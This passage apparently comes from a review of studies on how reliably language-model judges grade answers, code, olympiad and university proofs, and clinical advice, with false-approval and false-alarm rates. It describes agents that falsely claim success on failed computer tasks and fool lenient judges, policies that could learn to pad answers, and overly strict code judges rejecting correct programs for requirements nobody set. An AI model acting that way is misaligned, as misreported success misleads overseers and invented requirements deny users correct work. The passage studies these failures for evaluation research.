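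The best recent evidence on a strong judge comes from solar-cell research. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) wrote 755 questions whose answers they could compute from a database of 45,441 experimental devices. Some questions asked for a number from a single paper, and others for the median efficiency of a group of cells or a trend over several years. A small open model, Qwen3-14B, answered every question in six set-ups. In one it worked from memory, in four it used retrieved passages, and in the last it could also query the database. Of its 4,530 answers, 20.4% were right.

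Three judges graded them, first with only the question and answer and then with the computed reference. The balanced accuracies follow from the two error rates:

| Judge | Reference? | False approval rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 11.1% | 30.7% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.1% | 2.3% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 45.7% | 41.1% | 57% |
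| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 10.3% | 16.6% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 58.0% | 22.4% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 17.0% | 7.3% | 88% |

The false approval rate of 11.1% is lower than the older figures, but because four-fifths of the answers were wrong, about 38% of those Claude Opus 5.5 passed without a reference were wrong. It passed about 23% of all answers. Giving it the passages and query logs behind the answers made little difference, with 8.9% false approvals and 33.2% false alarms. Eight passages can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers. With this material, the judge put overall accuracy at 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure, but only because its false approvals and false alarms cancelled out.

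The rate also varied widely with the system that produced the answer. Without a reference, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 6 to 11% of the wrong answers based on retrieved text, but 46.6% of those from the set-up with database access. That set-up was by far the most accurate of the six, with 52.6% of its answers right, but the judge put the figure at 66.4%. When the judge could see the database queries and their results, it caught more errors, such as a mean computed in place of a median, but still passed 26.0% of the wrong answers. The small judges had a different weakness. Qwen3-14B passed 67.9% of the wrong answers it had itself given from memory, and ranked that set-up first of the six, although only 4.2% of the set-up's answers were right.

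These questions are unusually hard, since nobody could know most of the statistics without the database. But even on simpler questions about a figure from a single paper, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 35.0% of wrong answers when judging without a reference. Papers report many cells besides the best one, and an efficiency of 16.5% is plausible even if it belongs to the wrong cell.

### Feedback on students' programs

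Jain and colleagues studied a task with many acceptable answers and no simple answer key. Fourteen models each read 366 faulty programs that high-school students had submitted for 69 Python assignments, and wrote comments to help the students fix them. Human experts marked the comments from six of the models, spending about 200 hours on five of the six sets. Some 7.5% of the comments were invalid because they gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

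All 14 models then judged the comments. Most of them accepted more than 96% of the valid comments and rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this an "agreeableness bias". Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid ones, more than any other judge. All 14 judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have superseded them.

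A majority vote of all 14 judges, which developers often hope will make up for unreliable individual judges, caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues also tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four judges call it invalid. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and passed 95.5% of the valid ones. The share of invalid comments fell from 7.5% before judging to about 5.5% among those that passed the veto, compared with about 6% among those passed by a typical single judge.

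The veto helped more with estimating how good each model's feedback was overall. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points on one model's share of valid comments. The majority vote's largest error was 4.8 points, after the researchers had repaired many missing verdicts, and the veto's was 2.8 points. The researchers used some expert-marked data to set the veto at four votes, so the method still depends on human marking.

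Their last method, calibration, uses such data more fully. It takes the equation that links a judge's pass rate to the true accuracy and applies it to every pairing of model and judge at once. It estimates the quality of each model's feedback and each judge's error rates by finding the values that best fit the observed pass rates. Fourteen models and 14 judges give 196 observed pass rates and 42 values to estimate, and expert marks for five of the models anchor the solution. The largest error fell to 1.2 points.

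Calibration works if a judge has the same error rates for every model it grades. Jain and colleagues call that a strong assumption, and it failed in the solar-cell test, where Claude Opus 5.5's false approval rate ranged from under 10% to nearly 50% depending on the system it graded. Calibration also corrects only averages, so it can't identify which comments are invalid for a training procedure.

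Voting among newer judges still has limited benefit because they tend to fail on the same items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures this overlap on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs on chat, safety and reasoning. The errors of frontier judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the errors of different versions of Google's Gemini. Six frontier judges together provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges. Adding five weaker open-weight judges raised this to 3.8, but more independent evidence did not always make the majority vote more accurate.

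### Programs checked by running them

For complete programs, tests can replace the experts. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a large test-labelled set, *CodeJudgeBench*, after finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on the programming pairs in JudgeBench. They had strong models of the time write programs for 1,055 competition problems, repair faulty programs and predict the correct outputs for test inputs. A program counted as right only if it passed every test. This produced 5,352 pairs, and the judges had to choose the right answer in each without running any code.

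Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of the 26 judges, averaging 82.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Models that reason at length before replying did much better than the rest, and several older or specially trained judges stayed below 60%. Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 62.2% on roughly the hardest third of the program-writing pairs, but this is partly because the researchers defined difficulty by how many judges had failed. Newer models have replaced all 26 judges, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

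Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the programs. Twelve judges averaged 79.5% on pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 62.1% on pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger programmer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.5% on Claude's programs and 72.9% on its own. Part of the gap arises because each pair must include a failed program, and a stronger model fails mainly on harder problems. The same selection happens in training. As a policy improves, its remaining errors are on harder problems and probably look more like right answers, as with the database answers in the solar-cell test.

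Judges in training loops often score one answer at a time, and judges did worse on this test when they worked that way. When they gave each program a mark from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs tied. The reasoning model QwQ-32B gave the right program a higher mark in 46% of pairs, gave the wrong one a higher mark in 7%, and tied the rest. In nearly half of the pairs, then, a policy rewarded with those marks would gain nothing by writing the right program instead of the wrong one. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes the same difficulty in general conversation, where 12 judges without a reference answer gave marks that clustered near the top of the scale.

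Newer work on code also finds more wrong approvals than wrong rejections. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), 14 models had to decide whether programs satisfied stated properties, such as never misusing memory. They wrongly approved programs 1,069 times and wrongly rejected them 148 times. These counts depend partly on how many of the programs were faulty. The most common cause of wrong approvals, accounting for 44% of them, was an overlooked edge case. The models tended to trace ordinary input without looking for the unusual input that breaks the program.

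*OSReward* (2026) found that judges of AI agents that operate a computer wrongly passed failed runs about three times as often as they wrongly failed successful ones. Among the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. The judges' verdicts depended far more on the agent's own account of its work than on the screenshots, so a failed run that ended with a claim of success was easy to miss. Training on such verdicts would reward the agent for claiming success even when it had failed.

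### Easy questions and overly strict judges

Judges do well on a large share of ordinary grading. Li and colleagues mainly studied JEV, a cheap judge that returns only a verdict and its probability. On the 3,744 items where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra was right 94.4% of the time. Most of these items could be judged directly from the text, such as whether a supplied document supports an answer. JEV fell 7 to 28 points behind on specialist knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where a judge has to work out whether the answer is right. When given a reference answer, the best judges can be close to perfect, as Claude Opus 5.5 was on the solar-cell questions.

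Some judges make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers, especially when they grade against a reference answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers, and two of the researchers marked the same answers by hand. The judge had a false alarm rate of 15% and a false approval rate of 3%. It tended to reject answers that were correct but less specific than the official one. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports 66 overly strict verdicts and five overly lenient ones among 624 answers, mostly because the references were incomplete.

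Strictness is less common among recent judges working without a reference answer, but it does occur. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compares five judges with human specialists. Four gave scores 2 to 7 points too high on average. The exception was GPT-5.4, the most accurate of the five.

The clearest case of strictness comes from code review. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short task descriptions, each with either a correct program or a version with a known, usually planted, bug. The models had to say whether the program met the description, without running it. These are results for two of them on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of small Python tasks:

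| Judge and task set | Instructions | False approval rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | Yes or no | 2.4% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | Yes or no, then explain | 0% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | Yes or no | 3.7% | 35.9% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | Yes or no, then explain | 0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | Yes or no | 2.4% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | Yes or no, then explain | 1.2% | 34.1% |
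| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | Yes or no | 6.6% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | Yes or no, then explain | 6.9% | 55.7% |

Both models, now superseded, caught nearly all of the bugs but also rejected many correct programs. Asking GPT-4o for an explanation eliminated its few remaining approvals of buggy programs on these two sets but roughly doubled its rejections of correct ones, so its balanced accuracy on HumanEval fell from 86% to 71%. When it also had to propose a fix, it rejected 73% of the correct HumanEval programs.

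Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the five models gave for 4,190 wrong rejections. In 48% of cases the reason was a supposed flaw in the program's logic, often without an input on which the program would fail, and in another 14% it was a requirement that wasn't in the description. Some complaints may have been reasonable, since a short description leaves things open. But a policy trained on these verdicts would often get no reward for a correct program, and it might learn to write extra code for requirements that nobody had set.

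## Tests on mathematical proofs marked by experts

Graders can catch a wrong number with an answer key and a faulty program with test inputs, but they have no equally simple way to check a proof. A proof problem usually states its conclusion in advance, so correct and incorrect attempts can end with the same line. Graders therefore have to check the steps in between, and one false step can invalidate the whole argument because later steps build on it.

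*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges were much less accurate at grading proofs than at checking final answers. A judge that compared final answers with known ones passed 1 of 275 wrong answers and rejected 8 of 525 right ones. When five models sorted whole proofs into four grades without a reference solution, the best of them agreed with the experts 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

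On olympiad problems, the same few frontier models write and judge the proofs, so the solvers are as strong as the judges. A model that grades schoolwork, by contrast, usually knows far more than the pupils. To find out how often the judges of olympiad proofs are right, researchers have to pay mathematicians to read the proofs.

### Every step of 200 olympiad solutions

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 problems from ten recent contests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a North American competition for university students. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions in numbered steps, and the researchers kept 200 solutions containing 1,860 steps. A team of 52 annotators, most of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, marked every step with the official solutions for reference. Marking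 a solution took 90 minutes on average and was followed by three rounds of review. The whole process took more than 500 hours.

The annotators marked a step as wrong if it contained an error, depended on an earlier error, or used a theorem without meeting its conditions. By this strict standard, 58% of the steps were right, but only 42 of the 200 solutions were right throughout (calculated from the published percentages). Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only four fully correct solutions out of 72.

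Twenty-nine judges then marked the same steps, without the official solutions. A solution passed only if the judge passed every step. On whole solutions, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 89.7% and GPT-4.1 had 58.9%. GPT-4.1's score is close to chance, and a judge can get such a score by guessing, by rejecting nearly everything or by approving nearly everything.

The main results include a second score that settles most of this. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, and it drops when one rate is much lower than the other. If *p* is the share of right solutions that the judge passes and *q* is its catch rate, then balanced accuracy *B* and balanced F1 *F* are

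$$B = \frac{p+q}{2}, \qquad F = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

So *p* + *q* = 2*B* and *pq* = *BF*. Two numbers with a known sum and product are the roots of a quadratic equation:

$$x^2 - 2Bx + BF = 0, \qquad x = B \pm \sqrt{B(B-F)}$$

For GPT-4.1, *B* is 58.94% and *F* is 33.55%, so the equation's roots are 97.6% and 20.3%. The equation doesn't show which rate is which, but the paper's appendix has the full breakdown. GPT-4.1 approved 97.62% of the correct solutions and rejected 20.25% of the flawed ones, so it approved 126 of the 158 flawed solutions, or about four in five. For GPT-5, the roots are about 94% and 86%, and the larger one is the share of flawed solutions it rejected. GPT-5 approved only 10 flawed solutions but rejected 6 of the 42 correct ones.

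These are the rates for eight of the judges on whole solutions:

| Judge | False approval rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.3% | 14.3% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5% | 19.0% | 85.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 20.3% | 11.9% | 83.9% |
| o3 | 24.1% | 9.5% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.1% | 2.4% | 78.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 64.6% | 4.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.7% | 2.4% | 58.9% |
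| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.5% | 2.4% | 57.0% |

The weaker judges raise fewer false alarms than the stronger ones, but they fail because they approve almost everything. Pandit and colleagues note that the ranking roughly follows the models' ability to solve hard problems, and they suggest that a judge may need a minimum level of that ability to find errors. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the pattern still matters to developers who choose a cheap judge for a strong policy.

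GPT-5's result on whole solutions also slightly overstates how well it finds errors. It caught 78.7% of the wrong steps but 93.7% of the flawed solutions, because a single objection, even a mistaken one, is enough to fail a solution. Pandit and colleagues also scored how often a judge's first objection was to the first real error. Applying the quadratic formula to GPT-5's scores on that task gives a rate of about 68%, or 107 of the 158 flawed solutions. In roughly 40 others, GPT-5 rightly failed the solution but first objected to a different step.

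When judges approved a flawed step, the flaw was often that the argument proved only part of the conclusion. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomial expressions were equal at a single point, then matched their coefficients as if they were equal everywhere. That doesn't follow, since *x* and *x*² are both 1 at *x* = 1 but are different polynomials. The annotators caught the error, but Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized judge from ByteDance, marked the step correct without mentioning it. The same judge also approved a proof by cases that left out one of the cases.

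Longer reasoning improved gpt-oss-120B's judgements of single steps, raising its balanced F1 from 61.5% at low reasoning effort to 74.6% at high effort. A majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort runs of the smaller gpt-oss-20B was hardly better than one run. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge has to work through a proof step by step, so combining many quick judgements can't replace a careful reading.

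### Judging one's own proofs

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also judged their own solutions. Gemini passed 92.9% of the correct steps in its own work but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also had its lowest catch rate on its own errors. This may be because Gemini's errors are harder to spot rather than because it favours its own work, since GPT-5's catch rate was also lowest on Gemini's errors. All three judges were best at catching errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. Claude missed most of the errors that the two stronger models made.

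Pandit and colleagues used the same data to ask whether checking a solution is easier than writing one. For each solution that a model both wrote and judged, they compared the share of steps it got right with the share on which its verdict matched the annotators'. The share of matching verdicts was higher on all but a few problems. They take this as a hopeful sign that a judge may not need to be as strong as the model it judges.

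The comparison leaves open whether finding the error in a proof takes less ability than writing a correct proof. A judge that approved every step would match the annotators on exactly the steps that were right, so its share of matching judgments would equal the share of right steps. A higher share of matches therefore shows only that the judge does better than approving everything, which is a low bar. Among the general-purpose language models in the test, solving and judging were also roughly linked, which is a reason to doubt that finding errors takes less ability.

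### University mathematics

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) covers material from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses rather than olympiads. Its 272 problems come from textbooks and qualifying exams in ten fields, and five frontier models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for them. The 48 markers had all done at least PhD-level coursework, and they spent over 1,000 hours on the proofs. Where possible, two people marked each problem and a third settled disagreements. They gave marks from 0 to 1, and a proof needed at least 0.9 to pass, which allows a small oversight but no logical error.

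Seven judges marked the same proofs. They worked with detailed marking schemes, one for each problem, which GPT-5.2 Pro had drafted and the experts had revised. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. For three judges, the published rates are enough to work out the rest:

| Judge | Proofs passed | False approval rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | 61% |
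| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | 77% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts', but only because the good proofs it failed offset the flawed ones it passed. GPT-5.2 Pro was the best judge overall, yet about one in six of the proofs it passed was flawed, compared with one in three of all the proofs it judged.

The judges inflated marks more in some fields than in others. The largest gap above the experts' marks in any one field was 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen's and Llama's largest gaps were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. Across all fields, Llama's average mark was 0.90 and the experts' was 0.80. In complex analysis some judges marked lower than the experts, DeepSeek-V3 by 0.14 and Grok 4 by 0.15. Gonzalez and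 colleagues think that experts there accept routine steps which the judges require to be written out.

One combinatorics problem in the set is to prove a statement that is false as worded. A descent in an ordering of the numbers from 1 to *n* is a place where a number is followed by a smaller one, and *E(n,k)* is the number of orderings with exactly *k* descents. The statement is that the sum *E(n,0)* − *E(n,1)* + *E(n,2)* − … equals the number of orderings that alternately rise and fall. For *n* = 2, the only orderings are 1, 2 and 2, 1, with no descent and one descent, so the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, but at least one of them counts as alternately rising and falling. The statement fails for every even *n*, and the marking scheme includes a warning to markers about this.

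Any "proof" of the full statement must therefore contain an error, and a judge could discover this by trying *n* = 2. A judge that only follows the argument and checks whether it looks complete could easily miss it. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, a common difference was that the experts marked proofs down for false premises and missing assumptions, while the language-model judges often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure.

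Several simple explanations don't account for the leniency. Judges hardly favoured models from their own family. Asking for a pass or fail instead of a mark did not change the pattern. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated with the experts' about equally well under the ordinary marking scheme (0.69) and a stricter one that penalised advanced theorems used without proof (0.67). The two most lenient judges did give slightly higher marks to proofs dense with mathematical notation, but the correlations were only about 0.16. In runs where the judges also wrote a critique, they often named a serious flaw but still gave a passing mark. GPT-4-Turbo had done the same with planted errors in the FBI test.

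Some of these false approvals are less serious than they sound, because they include proofs with only one small, isolated mistake, which the experts mark at 0.75. But such near misses probably don't explain most of the false approvals. The average mark was 0.80 and 67.7% of proofs passed, so the proofs that failed must have averaged between 0.37 and 0.58, and a mark of 0.5 means a proof has significant flaws.

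Experts don't always agree with each other either. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), people and a language-model judge marked answers to 11 graduate problems in graph theory. Agreement between pairs of human markers ranged from a kappa of 0.48 to 0.83. The judge and the humans disagreed mostly about long-winded or nearly complete proofs. Eleven problems are very few, but the result suggests that a judge can't be expected to match experts perfectly on borderline work.

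### Why good averages can hide bad marks

Luong and colleagues report the most favourable numbers in this field. Their judge, ProofAutoGrader, is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. It marked 840 proofs by 14 public models, on 30 basic and 30 advanced problems, using the IMO's scale from 0 to 7. ProofAutoGrader's average marks for each model had a correlation of 0.96 with the experts' averages on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

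They nevertheless advise users to have people check individual marks, and based their own main results entirely on human marking. They found that ProofAutoGrader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes marked down correct but unconventional solutions.

Both the high correlation and the advice make sense, because errors in single marks largely cancel in an average. Suppose the judge's error on one proof is typically σ marks, and errors on different proofs are independent. Over *n* problems, the error in a model's average is then typically σ/√*n*. If the models' true averages have a standard deviation of *s*, the correlation between the judge's averages and the experts' is about

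$$r \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2/n}}$$

On the advanced problems, the experts' averages for the 14 models ranged from 3% to 66% of the available marks, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 marks out of 7. A poor judge whose errors had a standard deviation of 2 marks would be more than two marks off on roughly a third of all proofs. Over 30 problems, though, its averages would be off by only about 0.37 marks and would have a correlation of about 0.95 with the experts' averages, slightly better than the 0.93 that ProofAutoGrader achieved. A correlation this high is therefore good evidence that a judge can rank models of very different strength, but hardly any evidence that its individual marks are accurate.

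Correlation also ignores constant bias. A judge that gave every proof one mark more than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them. On 170 of Google's internal systems, ProofAutoGrader's correlation was lower, at 0.87. One likely reason is that many of those systems were versions of one another and had similar scores, which makes *s* smaller.

The researchers' other test, IMO-GradingBench, measures how accurately models mark individual proofs. It contains 1,000 expert-marked proofs, sorted into correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind ProofAutoGrader, put 44.3% of them in the right group, and OpenAI's o3 did best with 54.0%. These judges had only the problem and the proof, and Luong and colleagues point out that the missing reference solutions and guidelines explain part of the gap. Many of the mistakes were also off by only one group.

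A judge like ProofAutoGrader may therefore be good enough for choosing the better of two models. In training, random errors may also cancel out over many proofs, but if the judge always misses the same kind of flaw, training will keep rewarding the policy for it.

### Judges with a marking scheme

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tried to build the best judge they could for single marks. Their test set has 435 proofs by three models, again with expert marks from 0 to 7. For each problem Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme based on reference solutions, and the experts used these schemes too, though not rigidly. The table shows how many marks too high or too low each judge was on average:

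| Judge | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Without a reference solution or marking scheme, every judge gave too many marks, and the weaker ones gave over two too many. The extra marks went mostly to bad proofs. Without either, o3 gave proofs that deserved 0 to 2 marks an average of 1.7 too many, but gave good proofs about 0.8 fewer than it did with both. Ma and colleagues conclude that a judge without a solution or scheme can't assess how much progress a proof makes. In training, these marks would understate the difference between good and bad proofs.

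The marking scheme helped the judge more than the reference solution did. Some of that gain may come from the judge and the experts using the same scheme. When the researchers gave o3 a newly generated scheme that the experts hadn't used, its agreement with the experts fell.

The final judge, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 runs with both aids. It came within one mark of the experts on 77.7% of the proofs. The experts came within one mark of each other on 87.5% of the proofs that more than one of them marked. ProofGrader's remaining errors were nearly balanced, with 10.8% of proofs over-marked and 12.2% under-marked. Some of the over-marked proofs followed the layout of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods even though a central claim was false. ProofGrader under-marked others because it counted one flaw twice or deducted marks for unproved trivial details.

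To test whether such marks could guide the choice of proofs, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and had judges pick one per problem. ProofGrader's picks had an average expert mark of 4.14 out of 7. The picks of an o3 judge that could only pass or fail a proof averaged 2.48, and always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62. ProofGrader marks from 0 to 7, so it could rank an excellent proof above an adequate one, while the pass-or-fail judge couldn't distinguish between two proofs that both passed.

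A judge with a reference solution may not need to be a strong model. Grayzel's *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (August 2026) tested three cheap open-weight models on the 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, giving them reference solutions but no marking schemes. A mark of 6 or 7 counted as a pass. The experts had passed 341 proofs and failed 659.

When a proof needed approval from all three judges, they wrongly passed 45 proofs (a false approval rate of 6.8%) and wrongly failed 76 (a false alarm rate of 22.3%). With a majority vote, the false approval rate rose to about 16% and the false alarm rate fell to about 9%. On a sample of 200 proofs, the best cheap judges agreed with the experts' pass-or-fail marks about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The cheapest cost about a hundredth as much as Claude.

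Many of the 45 wrong passes were borderline. The experts gave 32 of them 4 or 5 marks, but Grayzel allowed the judges only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a judge that found a proof mostly right had to choose between 1 and 6. He then had GPT-5.5 mark 25 of the 45 again without showing it the earlier marks. It agreed with the experts on 15 and with the cheap judges on 10.

With a weaker solver, most of the approved proofs could be wrong. If only 50 of 1,000 proofs were right, the unanimous rule would approve about 39 correct proofs and about 65 flawed ones. Some public models were near that 5% success rate on the advanced problems from Luong and colleagues (2025).

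### Judges without a reference solution

When a policy works on unsolved problems, its judge has no reference solution. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, April 2026) tested this harder case by comparing GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on three sets of olympiad proofs. In two of the sets, a proof counted as correct only if it had received full marks. The third set came with pass or fail labels.

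Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also less consistent than the frontier models when they judged the same proof three times. Nearly all of the difference in accuracy between the two groups came from false approvals. The smaller models' false approval rate was 13.3 percentage points higher on average, while their false alarm rate differed by only 1.1 points.

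Naik and colleagues read many of the wrong approvals and found two patterns. Sometimes a judge repeated the flawed reasoning almost word for word and called it valid. At other times it identified a gap, supplied the missing argument itself, and then approved the proof as if the argument had been there all along. The second pattern may help explain why capable judges approve incomplete proofs, since a model that can supply a missing argument can also overlook that the proof lacked it.

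The judges' instructions had a large effect. When the prompt required a strict check of every step, most judges approved almost no flawed proofs but also rejected many correct ones. This prompt lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort by 27.3%.

The researchers then used an AI agent, Claude Code, to search for better prompts for gpt-oss-120B. One prompt used the second habit by telling the judge to repair the proof and to fail it if it needed any repair. With 12 prompts combined, the judge found 137 of 140 known errors, while the strictest single prompt found only 108. (GPT-5 Mini had identified the errors with the help of reference solutions, and the researchers checked 15 of its 140 descriptions.) However, finding an error with at least one of 12 prompts is easier than giving a correct verdict, because each prompt also leads the judge to report errors in some correct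 proofs, up to 37.3% of them with the worst prompt.

For actual verdicts, the researchers chose a second set of 12 prompt runs and passed a proof if at least eight runs approved it. On the proofs collected by Ma and colleagues, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120B with the same method had false approval and false alarm rates of 14% each. So part of the smaller judges' leniency came from using a single general prompt, which did not bring out all their ability to find errors.

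GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort did better still, approving only 5% of flawed proofs on IMO-GradingBench. This is hard to reconcile with the 38.0% that Gonzalez and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 Pro, which also had a marking scheme. Their judges had to give a mark before explaining it, while Naik and colleagues asked for an explanation with the verdict. The mathematics also differed, and about half of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench are mostly or completely wrong, which makes them easier to reject. A false approval rate measured on olympiad proofs may not hold for a university course, let alone for research.

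More elaborate instructions can also make a judge stricter without making it more accurate. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (October 2026) reported on a grading procedure for AI agents that mark proofs. With the model Luna-6 as judge, the procedure cut false approvals of proofs in ordinary language by a factor of up to 2.5. But false alarms increased, and overall agreement with the human markers did not improve.

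The procedure worked better on solutions written as code for a computer algebra system or for the formal proof checker Lean. On these, it raised agreement with human markers from 54.2% to 63.3% and reduced both kinds of mistake across all models combined. Formally checked proofs still require some judgement, because a model can validly prove a weaker statement than the one in the question. Gonzalez and colleagues cite this as one reason they relied on human experts.

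## AI judges compared with professionals in medicine, law and teaching

A professional's opinion is often the best standard available for assessing medical advice, a legal judgment or a reply to a pupil, whereas a proof is either valid or invalid even when markers disagree about how many marks it deserves. Studies in medicine, law and teaching therefore measure how closely an AI judge's verdicts match those of professionals, which is not quite the same as how often the AI judge is right.

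### Clinical advice in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges with six Rwandan clinicians. The sample has 524 questions, each written by a community health worker to resemble a real request for clinical help. Each question has answers from a local clinician and up to five language models, for a total of about 3,000 answers.

Two clinicians rated each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, missing information and likelihood of harm. If their ratings differed by more than a point, the two discussed them with a supervising clinician until the ratings were closer. A judge matched the clinicians on a criterion if there was a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

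| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Tendency on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Mixed |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Mostly harsher (8 criteria) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Mostly more lenient (8 criteria) |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed |

A weighted average of three judges matched the clinicians on five criteria, but the researchers had chosen the weights to fit these same clinicians' scores. A plain average of all five judges matched the clinicians on one criterion.

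All the judges failed at rating answers for demographic bias. The clinicians saw some bias based on characteristics such as age, gender or ethnicity, but the judges gave nearly every answer full marks for avoiding it. The judges did better on a related criterion, understanding of the local context, so unfamiliarity with Rwanda probably isn't the whole explanation. A criterion on which every answer gets full marks has no effect in training, because no answer can score higher than another on it.

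Claude, Gemini and GPT-OSS also favoured long answers much more than the clinicians did, although they were instructed to ignore length. All the judges except GPT-5 were too lenient about irrelevant content. A model trained on such marks could get higher marks by padding its answers.

As with the marks for proofs, matching an average is easier than matching single marks. On individual answers, the average kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians, and 0.53 between two judges. The clinicians' agreement was low even though they had discussed their larger disagreements, and the judges' higher agreement could reflect shared knowledge or shared mistakes. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that when a judge disagrees with the clinicians, the judge may sometimes be closer to the truth. The clinicians also tended to give higher ratings to answers written by other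 clinicians, perhaps because those answers suited local practice better or because the raters preferred a familiar style.

Results were much more favourable on OpenAI's HealthBench, another medical test, where GPT-4.1 matched human experts on all 34 criteria, according to Williams and colleagues. Clinicians write separate criteria for each HealthBench case, such as that the answer must name a drug and its dose, and the judge decides only whether the answer meets them. These criteria probably help a judge in the same way a reference answer does.

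The attraction of AI judges here is their low cost. The clinicians earned $9.17 per answer rated, about 75 times the cost of a rating by Claude. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, the study that produced the Rwandan data, estimates that checking one question per working day from each of the country's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the clinicians' fee.

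### Missed errors in other health-care studies

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates it compares, AI judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. The rate can depend heavily on how agreement is defined. One judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

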